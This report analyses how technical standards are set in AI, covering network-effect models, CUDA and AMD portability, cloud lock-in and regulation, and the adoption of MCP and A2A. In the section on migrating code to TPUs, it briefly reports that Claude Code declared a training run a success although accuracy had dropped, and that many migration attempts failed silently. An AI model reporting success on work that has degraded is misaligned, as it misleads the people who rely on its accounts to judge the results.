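This result depends on B's owner being able to pay. Suppose it can raise only 30, or 3 for each early user, so each would get 43 from B. A's owner can beat that by paying each of them a little over 8, or about 80 in total, and still recover 100, so A wins again. B's owner needs at least 50 up front to win, even though it stands to earn 300. This is the clearest case in which capital, rather than ownership of a technology, decides the standard.

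Katz and Shapiro's general findings in the 1986 paper are similar. When neither technology has a sponsor, the one that is better now has the advantage. When only one has a sponsor, that one has the advantage and may win even if it is inferior. When both have sponsors, the one that will be better later has the advantage.

The last finding is less obvious. Say that A costs a₁ per user to supply in the first period and a₂ in the second, that B costs b₁ and b₂, and that the two groups of users are the same size. The firm that wins the early users can later charge for its cost advantage plus an amount β for its larger network. As Farrell and Klemperer set it out, A's owner will cut its first price as far as a₁ − (b₂ − a₂ + β), and B's owner as far as b₁ − (a₂ − b₂ + β). A wins if its figure is lower, which simplifies to

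a₁ + 2a₂ < b₁ + 2b₂

Second-period costs count double because a low future cost makes winning more valuable to its owner and less valuable to the rival. If A costs 4 in the first period and 6 in the second, while B costs 7 and then 4, A is cheaper overall, at 10 against 11. But B wins, because with second-period costs doubled its total is 15 (7 + 8) and A's is 16 (4 + 12).

On this reasoning, a sponsor with a promising future could beat a currently better rival. Farrell and Klemperer doubt that real markets work so smoothly, because firms have to predict their later profits and then find the money to spend in advance, and borrowing limits make this harder. They also describe a bias towards persistence. If everyone knows that one firm will stay in the market after losing the first round and the other will leave, the first firm has more to gain from winning, because its rival would then leave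 and it would have the late users to itself. A company with large reserves is more likely to be the one that stays. Overall, Farrell and Klemperer expect the asymmetries to favour established and sponsored products.

### If A is free

AI protocols don't fit the simplest version of the example well, because the owner often charges nothing. MCP, for instance, is a free protocol with a sponsor. Suppose A is free and its owner makes money from models or compute. The owner can't collect 5 from each late user, so paying the early ones makes sense only if A's success raises the owner's profit on something else.

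Winning still costs 50 and brings in thirty users, so the owner must earn over about 1.67 more per user than it would have if B had won. Suppose the owner earns 20 from each customer who buys its models. If it would supply 40% of the thirty users whichever technology they adopted, it gains nothing from A's success. If A's success raises its share to 50%, it gains three customers worth 60, which is more than the 50 it spent.

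The sponsor of a free protocol has a reason to pay for its adoption only if the protocol steers users towards the sponsor's own products or expands the whole market. If the sponsor only wants to expand the market, it has no particular reason to prefer its own protocol over an equally good one from someone else. A company that sells models to many customers, for example, might be willing to fund either.

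The late users would also be better off, with 35 each instead of 30. But they still prefer A to leaving as a group by a margin of 5. Instead of charging a fee, the owner could change the rules in ways that leave each of them worse off by almost that much. It could do so only if it still controlled the rules and users couldn't keep using the old version.

The table gives the outcomes. The last row assumes that A's success earns its owner an extra 2 per user elsewhere.

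| Case | Winner | Each early user gets | Each late user gets | Winning sponsor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has a sponsor | B | 40 | 40 | None |
| Only A has a sponsor | A | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Both have rich sponsors | B | 45 | 25 | 250 |
| Both have sponsors, but B's can spend only 30 | A | 43 | 30 | 20 |
| A is free and earns its owner nothing elsewhere | B | 40 | 40 | None |
| A is free and earns its owner 2 per user elsewhere | A | 40 | 35 | 10 |

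### Leaving an installed standard

The example assumes that the members of each group choose together, which favors the users. If each late user chose alone and expected everyone else to adopt A, B would be worth only 10 + 1 = 11 to that user, and A's owner could charge up to 24 before the user left. Most of the owner's power in this case comes from the users' inability to coordinate, so anything that helps them move together reduces it.

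The same problem arises when a better technology appears later. Suppose all thirty users have A, which is free, when B arrives. A user who switches alone goes from 35 to 11. If k users switch together, each gets 10 + k, so at least 26 of the thirty have to switch together to be better off than they were with A.

*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) studies such transitions when users can only move gradually. The first to switch suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, so users may stay with an old standard even when they would all gain from the new one. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. They also found the opposite problem, excess momentum, in which users rush to a new standard and strand those still on the old one. In their model, a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently, and announcing a product early can determine whether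 an innovation succeeds.

In a paper from the year before, the same authors found that, holding everyone's preferences fixed, each user does better by moving earlier. Farrell and Klemperer call this the "New Hampshire Theorem", after the state whose early presidential primary gives its voters extra influence. Early users of a protocol have similar influence over what later users can sensibly choose. A sponsor may therefore get more for its money from a few early users than from many late ones.

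Farrell and Klemperer mention that users can leave a standard more easily when rapid growth makes existing users less important relative to new ones, or when products support both standards at once. Large users can also lead a move, because they lose less by going first and others are likely to follow. All of these could apply to AI agents. By 2025, few organisations used agents in most of their business functions, and software can often support a second protocol with modest effort. Excess inertia may therefore be weaker now than it will be once companies have built more of their work around a protocol.

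A contract could also solve the coordination problem in theory. The seller of a new technology could tie each user's price to how many others join, and make it low enough that joining is safe even if nobody else does. Farrell and Klemperer note that such contracts are rare. They suggest this is partly because buyers may doubt that a new supplier could afford the refunds if the network failed. A rich company could make a more believable promise, so capital might also help a company set a standard in this way.

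Theory also gives some reason for optimism. Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009) modelled firms that repeatedly choose whether to make their products compatible. As long as network effects aren't too strong, firms that start at similar sizes choose compatibility. If one pulls ahead and makes its product incompatible, the smaller firm cuts its prices to catch up, until both want compatibility again. This keeps any firm from dominating in the long run. The result seems relevant to AI, where the leading labs are close in quality and often overtake each other. But a small firm can respond this way only if it can afford the price cuts.

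### The opposing model

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, expect shared protocols to weaken large firms. They start from the economist Ronald Coase's theory that firms exist because directing people inside a company can be cheaper than finding, negotiating with and monitoring outside suppliers. If AI agents make it much cheaper to use outsiders, companies will buy more work from specialists and do less themselves.

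Klein and Wieczorek describe a "headless" firm, in which the user interface is separate from the systems that do the work. They compare its structure to an hourglass. At the top, an interface turns a user's request into a plan. At the bottom, many competing agents each do one kind of work well. A thin shared protocol connects the two. Klein and Wieczorek expect this protocol layer to become a commodity that captures little value, while profits go to companies that understand the user or know a specialised field.

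Their model divides the total cost of coordination, C, into the costs of integration, verification and governance. Integration means building and maintaining the links between agents. As with applications and tools, a shared protocol removes most of these links, so 50 agents need 50 instead of 1,225. Integration costs then grow in proportion to the number of agents, n, instead of n², so doubling the number of agents doubles the cost instead of roughly quadrupling it.

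Verification means checking the work, and here the argument is less secure. For a task that uses k agents, the model puts the cost at

b·k^γ + d·q·k²

The first term is the cost of checking each agent's output with reusable tests. The exponent γ has to be below 1, so that checking costs grow more slowly than the number of agents. The second term is the cost of checking that different agents' outputs agree, and q measures how often a task needs these checks. The constants b and d set the cost of each kind of check.

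If b and d are 1, γ is 0.5 and q is 0.1, checking a task with four agents costs 2 + 1.6 = 3.6. With sixteen agents it costs 4 + 25.6 = 29.6, more than eight times as much, so reusable tests aren't enough. Klein and Wieczorek say the hourglass is stable if and only if the cost of verifying each task grows more slowly than k. Because of the second term, q must be close to zero or fall quickly as tasks involve more agents. They expect this in work such as research, where people can easily review or undo the results, but not in core financial ledgers or safety-critical control systems.

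The model makes two predictions:

1. The cost of adding one more agent or service stays about the same however many are already connected.
2. The total cost of coordination per task stays roughly stable as the number of agents grows.

Companies could test the first prediction with records of how long developers spend on each new connection, and the second by tracking coordination costs over time. Klein and Wieczorek leave a full test to future work. They say that connecting a new tool through MCP often takes roughly constant effort, but they describe the early evidence as partly anecdotal. They also acknowledge that they assume γ is below 1 without deriving it. As they disclose in the paper, both founded Mantix, which builds infrastructure for businesses that use AI agents. They therefore have a commercial interest in the future they describe, which is a reason to want independent tests of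 the predictions.

Even if both predictions came true, the protocol's owner could still have power, because the model measures the engineering effort of coordination and leaves out any fee for using the protocol. In the example with A and B, connecting each new user could take the same effort while A's owner charged every late user 5. The equations don't establish that a protocol captures little value, which is a separate argument about competition.

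Klein and Wieczorek describe an important exception, the "thick waist", in which the orchestrator also controls identity, reputation or prices. Its owner can then become a gatekeeper that takes a share of everyone's income. They think open standards such as MCP reduce this risk, but only if no vendor controls the standard or adds proprietary extensions. They also expect a small number of "massive orchestrators", which they call "protocol-setters", to exist alongside many specialised firms. Their argument is therefore more compatible with concentrated power than the paper's title suggests. They mainly expect ordinary companies to break up, and this could happen even if a few very large ones controlled the connections between the pieces.

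Their best argument against the theory of sponsorship is that AI agents can write adapters, software that connects incompatible systems, and update them when either side changes. Suppose the late users in the example could buy an adapter for 7 each that let B work fully with A. B would then be worth 40 − 7 = 33 to each of them, so A's owner could charge each at most 2. It would collect 40 in total, less than the 50 it paid to the early users, so the plan would lose money. The plan would lose money with any adapter priced below 7.5.

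If AI makes adapters that cheap, it weakens the main way capital could buy the power to set a standard. But an adapter only translates between formats, so it can't help an agent that a company refuses to deal with.

### Influence in standards committees

Companies also agree on standards in committees, where they negotiate instead of competing directly for users. Several studies that predate AI agents looked at what gives a company influence in these committees.

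*Technological Choice in Voluntary Standards Committees* (Weiss and Sirbu, 1990) found that committees choosing between competing technologies were more likely to adopt one if larger firms backed it and if its supporters submitted more written contributions. This is fairly direct evidence that resources help, since writing technical proposals takes engineers' time and large firms have more engineers. But a firm's size also reflects how many customers it has, and a committee might reasonably give weight to that. Large firms may also be better at spotting which technology will win. The result probably applies to AI protocols whose rules companies settle together, but it is much weaker evidence about protocols that one company writes and publishes by itself.

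Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) studied delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards and works by consensus. Its production of standards slowed between 1993 and 2003, which Simcoe linked to the commercialisation of the internet, because participants had more money to fight over. Consensus limits a rich company's power, because other participants can hold up a proposal that would favour that company too much.

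In AI, a consensus process could either limit or increase the power of large companies. Smaller companies could use it to block a rule they dislike. But delay matters in a field where the leading model has changed about every four months, and a company with enough users can publish its own protocol before a committee agrees on one. Slow committees may therefore increase the influence of whoever moves first, which would be consistent with the theory of early adoption.

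*Social Capital for Hire?* (Dokko and Rosenkopf, 2010) followed engineers who changed jobs in the American wireless industry and found that firms gained influence in standards committees by hiring people who already had good connections there. Some of the influence therefore moved with the engineers. This fits AI quite well, because the largest companies have offered researchers enormous pay and could do the same for the people who maintain important protocols. A rival could also hire those people away, so the influence may not last.

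## Do chip and cloud owners set rules for the software above them?

CUDA, the software Nvidia supplies for programming its chips, is the strongest candidate for a standard that grew out of owning chips. Most AI software relies on it, and rival chip designers have had to imitate it. But CUDA spread years before Nvidia was rich, and AI-written code is making it easier to leave. Customers also find it hard to leave the big cloud companies, but mostly because of fees and because services work differently on each cloud.

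### How software comes to depend on CUDA

Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) do thousands of small calculations at once. Developers program them with CUDA, which consists of extensions to ordinary programming languages, a compiler that translates the code for the chip, and libraries of ready-made code. A developer writes a short program called a kernel, and thousands of copies of it run side by side on different numbers. To make a kernel fast, the developer has to fit it to the chip, for instance by dividing a large table of numbers into blocks small enough for the chip's fastest memory. A kernel tuned for one company's chip may therefore be slow on another's, even if it runs.

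Few AI researchers write kernels. They usually write in Python with PyTorch, a popular framework for building models, and PyTorch calls Nvidia's libraries for common operations such as multiplying matrices. A researcher can therefore depend on CUDA without writing any CUDA code.

AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in selling GPUs, has made its chips look like Nvidia's to this software. According to *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026), PyTorch labels AMD chips "cuda" too, and a check for CUDA returns "True" on El Capitan, a supercomputer with AMD chips. PyTorch then sends the commands through HIP, AMD's imitation of CUDA, to AMD's own libraries. AMD also offers a tool that translates CUDA source code, which in simple cases only requires changing names.

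Nvidia also influences how chips store numbers. Developers can shrink a model by storing each number in four bits and giving each block of numbers a shared scaling factor. The open industry standard, MXFP4, uses one 8-bit factor for every 32 numbers, or 4.25 bits per number in total. Nvidia's format, NVFP4, uses one for every 16, or about 4.5 bits, and is more accurate. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) report in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat* that NVFP4 is fast becoming the default for models stored this way. AMD had built its chips around the open standard, but its new MI455X supports Nvidia's format too. NVFP4 may be spreading because it is more accurate or because most of the chips are Nvidia's. Either way, it does little to tie customers to Nvidia, since AMD's chips can also read it.

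The links between chips are harder to imitate. Large models run on many chips at once, and Nvidia connects its own with a proprietary link called NVLink. AMD's newest rack, which holds 72 chips, connects them with a version of the open standard UALink and connects to other racks with another open standard, Ultra Ethernet. Shan and colleagues point out that only Broadcom sells a fast enough switch for the links inside the rack. AMD therefore depends on Broadcom, even though open standards in theory give its customers a choice of suppliers.

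### What it costs to leave

Moving a large program by hand is slow and expensive. *More with Less* (2026) cites an estimate of over $11 million per 100,000 lines of scientific code, and *Kaizen* (2026) puts the time for large codebases at months. These figures are for scientific programs, many of which contain a lot of chip-specific code. AI projects that leave that code to PyTorch should be easier to move.

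Compilers help software run on more than one company's chips. PyTorch can generate code in Triton, a language that compilers can translate for either Nvidia's or AMD's chips. By its own account, Modular (2025), which sells a compiler for several companies' chips, had its software running on a new AMD chip straight away and needed two weeks to tune it. *Claude Code Ports NVIDIA CUDA to AMD ROCm in 30 Minutes* notes that earlier efforts such as ZLUDA, a compatibility layer for running CUDA programs on AMD chips, did not end Nvidia's dominance.

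AI agents can now do much of the rest. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Code move ten published research projects from Nvidia GPUs to Google's TPUs, then compared the results with the original code running on a GPU. Eight of the ten migrations passed the main test, which was whether the TPU version preserved the project's key result or, if the original code had missed that result, matched the GPU version. The median model cost was $9.74 per project, and the median migration time was under two hours. But people had to step in an average of 2.4 times per project, and 53 of the 70 attempts failed, 26 of them without an error message.

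Silent failures are the main reason to be cautious about such low prices. In a separate trial, Claude Code spread a training run over four TPU chips and reported success, although accuracy had fallen from 86.53% to 84.89%. Training changes a model by an amount called the gradient, which developers often cap. The GPU version capped the gradient once for the whole batch, while the TPU version capped it on each chip and then took the average, which probably caused the drop. Suppose the cap is 1 and the chips' gradients are 4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Averaging first gives 1.3, which the cap reduces to 1. Capping first gives an average of 0.55, so the model changes by only about half as much at that step.

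These projects were small enough to test on a single chip with 16 GB of memory, and the researchers favoured ones that looked feasible. Anthropic says its Claude Mythos Preview model made a similar saving on a commercial system, cutting the software work needed to start using AMD's MI355X from up to 12 months to about three days (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). The figure covers only prompt processing, the first stage of answering a request, for one model.

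A program may run on a new chip but leave much of the chip's capacity unused. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) describes how engineers tuned the software after they first got the MiniMax M3 model working on the MI355X chip. In one test, tuning raised output from 109.1 to 342.4 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip. Without the tuning, a company would have needed more than three times as many chips for the same output.

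Shan and colleagues once thought AMD had no chance of catching Nvidia, but now think it has a great chance if it solves its production problems and finds its engineers enough chips for testing. They say AI agents let their team of "2.5 engineers" make fixes that would have been impossible three to six months earlier. But each agent has to test its code on real hardware, and AMD has less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable development capacity. AMD missed a target for matching Nvidia's automated tests partly because managers moved machines away from the team doing the work. AI may therefore reduce Nvidia's advantage in engineers while making its advantage in spare chips more important.

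### Did capital create CUDA, or CUDA the capital?

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, when it mainly sold graphics cards for video games. The tools were free and ran on ordinary consumer cards, so a student could learn CUDA on a home computer. Apple, Intel and AMD soon backed OpenCL, an open alternative that worked on several companies' chips. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, on two Nvidia gaming cards. Intel's revenue that year was about twelve times Nvidia's. OpenCL still did not become the standard in AI research, which suggests that the richest company's choice does not always prevail.

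Nvidia used revenue from graphics cards to fund CUDA's development for years before AI brought in much money, as a sponsor does when it subsidises early users. Its later wealth from AI has helped to protect the standard by paying for engineers and test machines. Nvidia can also afford to absorb competitors. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes a $20 billion deal that brought the chip designer Groq's technology into Nvidia.

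Owning compute explains even less about who sets software standards. Nvidia sells most of its chips, and its customers include the largest owners of AI compute. Google owns the most AI compute and has its own framework, JAX. But in October 2026 it joined Meta in releasing TorchTPU, which lets developers use PyTorch, a framework Meta started, more directly on Google's chips. Google presumably adapted to PyTorch because so many developers already use it.

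Nvidia still controls CUDA itself and decides what to add and when. Since 2021, its licence has forbidden users to reverse-engineer the output of its tools to run it on other companies' hardware, which restricts translation layers such as ZLUDA. The licence hasn't stopped AMD from offering commands with similar names, or developers from translating source code they wrote themselves.

### Amazon's storage interface

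The closest equivalent to CUDA in cloud computing is the interface of Amazon's storage service, S3, which launched in 2006. Programs store, fetch, list and delete files in named containers by sending simple web requests. Google, Cloudflare and many smaller companies accept requests in the same format, as does free software that a firm can run on its own machines. Developers can often switch between these services by changing a web address and access keys. Microsoft kept its own interface. Amazon earns nothing when someone uses the S3 format to store files with Cloudflare.

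Amazon still has some influence over the companies that copied it. In January 2025 it changed its developer tools to add a new check to uploads by default. Uploads to Cloudflare and some other compatible services then failed until developers changed a setting or the service added support. Amazon could make this change without asking these companies, but its power to set the protocol was mild because developers could keep using the older tools.

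The shared format makes the code portable, but customers still have to move their files, and cloud companies have charged for taking data out. At an illustrative five cents per gigabyte, moving a million gigabytes would cost $50,000. Most other cloud services have no shared format. For example, each cloud records in its own way which employees and programs may read a file, so a customer who moves has to rebuild and test those permissions.

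Discounts for committed spending add a temporary barrier to switching. Suppose a customer has promised to spend £10 million with one cloud provider this year, and a rival offers to do £2 million of that work for £1.6 million. The customer would still owe the first provider £10 million, so accepting the offer would raise its total bill to £11.6 million. Once the commitment ends, moving that work would save £400,000.

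### What the regulators found

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) studied these barriers for almost two years. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year. It also found that exit fees and incompatible services lock customers into their first choice, so the low switching rate doesn't necessarily mean that they are satisfied. Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. If prices were 5% higher than in a healthy market, British customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year.

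The findings on each barrier were less uniform. The communications regulator Ofcom had worried that committed-spend discounts push customers towards a single cloud, according to Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*. The CMA decided that the discounts did not harm competition in their current form and that rivals could profitably compete against them. Some customers didn't name exit fees as the deciding factor, but the CMA's *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees* says the fees may still have affected them.

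The inquiry also found in mid-2025 that AI had not yet changed competition between clouds much and played a limited role in customers' choice of provider. The lock-in therefore existed before AI capital could have caused it, though the CMA expected AI to matter more later.

The inquiry group at the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recommended investigations that could have led to binding rules for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, but the CMA's board chose voluntary commitments instead. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (March 2026) reports that both companies agreed to drop exit fees for British customers who switch, for at least 180 days, and to lower the fees for using several clouds together. The head of Civo, a smaller British cloud company, doubted that voluntary steps would have much effect, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice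 changes spark mixed industry reaction*.

By October AWS and Microsoft had both dropped the switching fees and connected their data centres directly to rivals', starting with Google's. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) still wants them to make logins and access easier to manage across clouds, according to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026). The CMA plans another update in spring 2027 and hasn't ruled out a formal investigation. According to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), it began collecting evidence in November on access management and on Kubernetes, an open-source system for running applications across many machines.

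The European Union has gone further by putting switching rules into law through its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. The Act bans obstacles to switching and, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*, ends switching fees from 2027. Until fees end on 12 January, providers may still charge what a switch costs them. The European Commission has also been investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft should count as "gatekeepers" in cloud computing under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act. If designated, they would have six months to comply with that Act's obligations, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*.

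These measures deal with fees more easily than with technical differences. A regulator can set a fee to zero, but a command in one database may have no simple equivalent in another with different features. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching "at least to a degree".

### Conditions on scarce compute

A supplier could also use its power directly, by selling scarce chips or cloud capacity only to customers who accept its technical rules. There is little public record of this, but most supply contracts are confidential, so the lack of published cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

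One reported case comes close. In 2024, according to The Information, Nvidia pressed Microsoft to put its new Blackwell chips in racks Nvidia had designed. Microsoft objected that this would make it harder to switch to other chips, and Nvidia let Microsoft use its own racks. Nvidia evidently wanted to set the standard, but Microsoft was a large enough customer to refuse. A small cloud company might have found it harder to do so.

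Nvidia has had more success with its own suppliers. Shan and colleagues report that it demanded memory for its Rubin chips that ran much faster than the original specification from JEDEC, the body that writes memory standards. The memory makers reworked their products to comply, which delayed production. Nvidia was a large enough buyer to override a formal standard, but its requirement applied to parts inside its own product and didn't bind the software running on top.

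AMD has attracted customers by giving OpenAI and Meta the right to its shares as they buy its chips. Shan and colleagues calculate that if the two companies buy enough and AMD's share price reaches $600, the shares would be worth about 105% of what they paid for the chips, so AMD would in effect have paid them to take the chips. This closely resembles a sponsor paying early users, except that the challenger is paying and the likely effect is to weaken Nvidia's standard.

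The CMA's clearest example of a company using power in one market to gain in another is Microsoft, whose power came from its software. Microsoft charged Amazon and Google more for some of its programs, such as Windows Server, than it charged some of its own cloud customers, so businesses that already depended on those programs had a reason to rent Microsoft's computers. The CMA found that this reduced competition, and in October 2026 it proposed a designation for Microsoft's business software that would allow binding rules. The consultation on the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) has closed, and a final decision is due by February 2027.

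The second of the four conditions, that others adopt a company's rules because of its capital, is the hardest to find in these cases. CUDA comes nearest to meeting all four, but it spread before Nvidia had much AI capital. Cloud companies meet the conditions on control and switching costs within their own services, but each sets different rules for its own customers, which is closer to ordinary market power than to setting a standard for everyone. Microsoft now even lets AI agents operate its cloud through MCP, a protocol created by Anthropic, which rents most of its compute.

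| Case | Are the inputs concentrated? | Did others adopt the rules because of capital? | Does the owner keep control? | Is leaving costly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | Yes, though Nvidia had little AI capital when it spread | Mostly no; capital now helps to maintain it | Yes over CUDA, no over PyTorch | Yes, but less each year |
| S3 interface | Moderately | Unclear; Amazon was early | Partly; compatible services have to follow its changes | Not for the code; moving the data can be |
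| Each cloud's own services | Yes, in Britain | Partly; customers take them along with the cloud | Yes, over its own customers | Yes |
| Conditions on scarce compute | Yes for chips | Little public evidence | Unknown | Unknown |

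## Who wrote the protocols that AI agents use, and why did they spread?

Anthropic wrote MCP, now the usual way to connect AI applications to tools, and Google wrote A2A, the most widely supported protocol between agents from different suppliers. Both companies had billions of dollars. But OpenAI's attempt at a standard, ChatGPT plugins, failed even though OpenAI then had similar funding to Anthropic's and far more users, and IBM gave up a protocol that competed with A2A. Money seems to have enabled companies to compete, but not to have determined which protocols spread.

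### How an MCP request works

MCP connects three pieces of software. The host is the AI application that a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools, such as weather reports or searches of a company database, and may run on the user's computer or elsewhere. The client is the part of the host that handles the link to one server, so a host connected to five servers runs five clients.

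Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses the example of a weather report for San Francisco. The exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The host starts a client for the weather server.
2. The client asks the server which tools it has. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in plain English and a schema, which defines the inputs. The weather tool needs a location and also accepts a choice of units.
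3. The host combines these tools with those from its other servers and gives the whole list to the model.
4. The model reads the user's question, picks the weather tool and fills in "San Francisco".
5. The client sends the server a call with the tool's name and inputs.
6. The server runs the tool and returns the result, 68°F and partly cloudy. The host passes this to the model, which writes the answer.

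If an input is wrong, such as a departure date in the past, the server returns an explanation, and the model can correct the call and try again. The server can also request something it needs before finishing, such as the user's confirmation.

Steps 3 and 4 rely on a separate interface called tool calling. AI Engineer's *Model Context Protocol* explains that the model only proposes an operation and its inputs, and that ordinary code carries it out. The host translates MCP's list of tools into the format its model expects, so the same server can work with models from rival companies.

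### What the protocol fixes and what it leaves open

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies what software must, should and may do. Under its July 2026 rules, a server that offers tools must list them on request, describe their inputs with a valid schema and check the inputs it receives. The list may differ between users with different permissions but must not otherwise vary between connections. A client must treat a server's information about how its tools behave as untrusted unless it trusts the server.

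The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves open many of the choices with commercial or legal consequences. It doesn't require any particular user interface or model. A person should be able to refuse a tool call, but an application that never asks still complies. MCP's maintainers acknowledge that it can't enforce its own security principles. The host controls which servers it connects to, what permissions they get and when the user has to consent.

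MCP settles much less in advance than Gondauri and Batiashvili thought a protocol might. It has rules for how a client proves that a user has granted access, but others decide whether to grant that access, and separate protocols handle payment.

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, by Kang and Diponegoro (2026), examined five agent protocols for six features that agents would need to make decisions as a group, including admitting members, voting, referring a decision to a person and keeping a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. None of the protocols fully supported any of the six. MCP and A2A each scored one point out of twelve, with MCP's point given for partial record-keeping. Kang and Diponegoro assessed an earlier version of MCP, but its July 2026 rules still leave human approval optional. For now, the companies that run hosts and servers make most of these choices,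 as Anthropic does for Claude Desktop and OpenAI does for ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's early attempts

Google had much of the idea behind MCP five years before Anthropic released it. In 2019 its researchers published a collection of more than 20,000 conversations in which an assistant used services for banking, travel and other purposes. Each service had a plain description, and a model could use a service it had never seen by reading that description. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) matches the parts of those descriptions almost one for one with the parts of an MCP tool. Google had plenty of money to turn the work into a standard, but the work remained largely a research project.

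OpenAI made the first prominent attempt at a product connecting a model to outside services with ChatGPT plugins in March 2023. A company could describe its existing online service in two files, one documenting the service's commands and the other explaining the plugin's purpose. ChatGPT showed this information to the model, which could then call the service. Twelve companies, including Expedia, Shopify and Slack, built the first plugins, and other developers joined a waitlist. In *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI said it expected open standards to emerge and described its format as "an early attempt" at one.

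OpenAI was in a strong position. Microsoft had reportedly agreed to invest $10 billion two months earlier, and ChatGPT was the best-known AI product in the world. In May 2023 Microsoft also said it would use the same plugin format in its own assistants.

Plugins failed anyway, and by December 2023 OpenAI was asking developers to rebuild them as GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that people could make without writing code. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that plugins lacked "product market fit". Several developers objected because plugins could do more than GPTs. The store had a little over 1,000 plugins when OpenAI closed it, and the last conversations that used them ended in April 2024. Zapier, one of the twelve launch partners, now tells users to replace its old plugin with its MCP server.

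The most likely reason is that few people wanted to use plugins inside a chat. In *ChatGPT plugins don't have PMF*, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in June 2023 that he used OpenAI's own browsing and coding tools every day but hadn't stuck with any plugin from another company. He liked another developer's explanation that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website, while those who don't struggle to steer the model towards it. OpenAI could pay for a better format or more plugins, but neither would have made chat a better way to book a flight.

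In June 2023 OpenAI released function calling, its version of tool calling. A developer's program sends the model a list of functions with its request, and the model replies with the name of a function and the inputs to use. Other model suppliers offer similar features. Developers still had to write the code that linked each application to each tool, though MCP later removed most of that work.

### A format that spread by copying

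OpenAI had more success with the request format for its models, which it didn't promote as an industry standard. To get a reply, a program sends the model's name and the conversation so far, with each message labeled by who wrote it. Many other suppliers, including Google and DeepSeek, accept requests in the same format, as does vLLM, free software for running open-weight models. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) describes another model service that accepts it, ASI:One, from an alliance that includes the agent company Fetch.ai.

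Suppliers copied OpenAI's format because so many programs already used it. A customer can often try a different model by changing only the web address, access key and model name. Amazon's S3 storage format makes switching suppliers similarly easy. Capital probably helped indirectly, since OpenAI needed a lot of it to build the models that attracted developers. But the copying also makes it easier for customers to leave OpenAI, which earns nothing when they send the same request to DeepSeek. OpenAI also can't force imitators to follow its changes, so they could keep accepting the old format when it introduced a newer one in March 2025.

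### How MCP won over Anthropic's rivals

Two Anthropic employees, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, created MCP, and the company released it on 25 November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, the release included the specification, software development kits (SDKs) with ready-made code for building clients and servers, and support in Claude Desktop. Anthropic also supplied finished servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other popular systems. Block and Apollo had already adopted MCP, and four makers of coding tools were working with it.

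The finished servers subsidized early users by saving them engineering work. Someone who installed Claude Desktop could connect it to useful tools straight away. Building the servers probably cost very little compared with what Anthropic spent on compute, and a much smaller company could have afforded it. But a smaller company would have lacked a popular application and a leading model to go with them. Anthropic was also well funded. Amazon had doubled its total commitment to the company to $8 billion three days before the release.

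The Model Context Protocol started simple. Willison (2024) wrote on launch day that the first working version used Claude Desktop, which ran each server as a program on the user's own computer. The first design principle in the March 2025 specification is that servers "should be extremely easy to build" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Anthropic also said its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model was good at writing servers quickly, which made joining even easier.

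Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol* lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the major AI companies that adopted the protocol after its release. OpenAI announced its support in March 2025, and Google DeepMind followed in April.

Developers had begun moving to MCP before OpenAI announced its support on 26 March 2025. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) counted the new MCP projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. There were 1,163 in February 2025, 1,860 in March and 2,144 in April. OpenAI's announcement came too late in March to explain most of that month's increase. For the rest of 2025, the number stayed between about 1,200 and 1,800 a month, so support from OpenAI and Google didn't start a lasting acceleration.

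A larger increase came in 2026. New projects rose from 1,918 in January to 4,026 in March, and about half of the projects in the study date from the first six months of that year. The increase followed MCP's move to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in December 2025 and the launch of an extension called MCP Apps in January. Chidambaram and colleagues don't claim that either event caused the growth. Better coding agents may also have contributed by making projects easier to start.

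### Google, IBM and communication between agents

Google launched A2A in April 2025 with more than 50 partners. The protocol lets one agent hand a task to another. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists what it can do and how to contact it. For example, a trip-planning agent could read the card of an airline's agent and send it a booking task without any information about how that agent works internally.

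Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation two months later. According to Dey and Viradecha, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Cisco, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined Google as founding partners. Amazon and Microsoft are Google's largest rivals in cloud computing, and both have since added support for A2A to their clouds.

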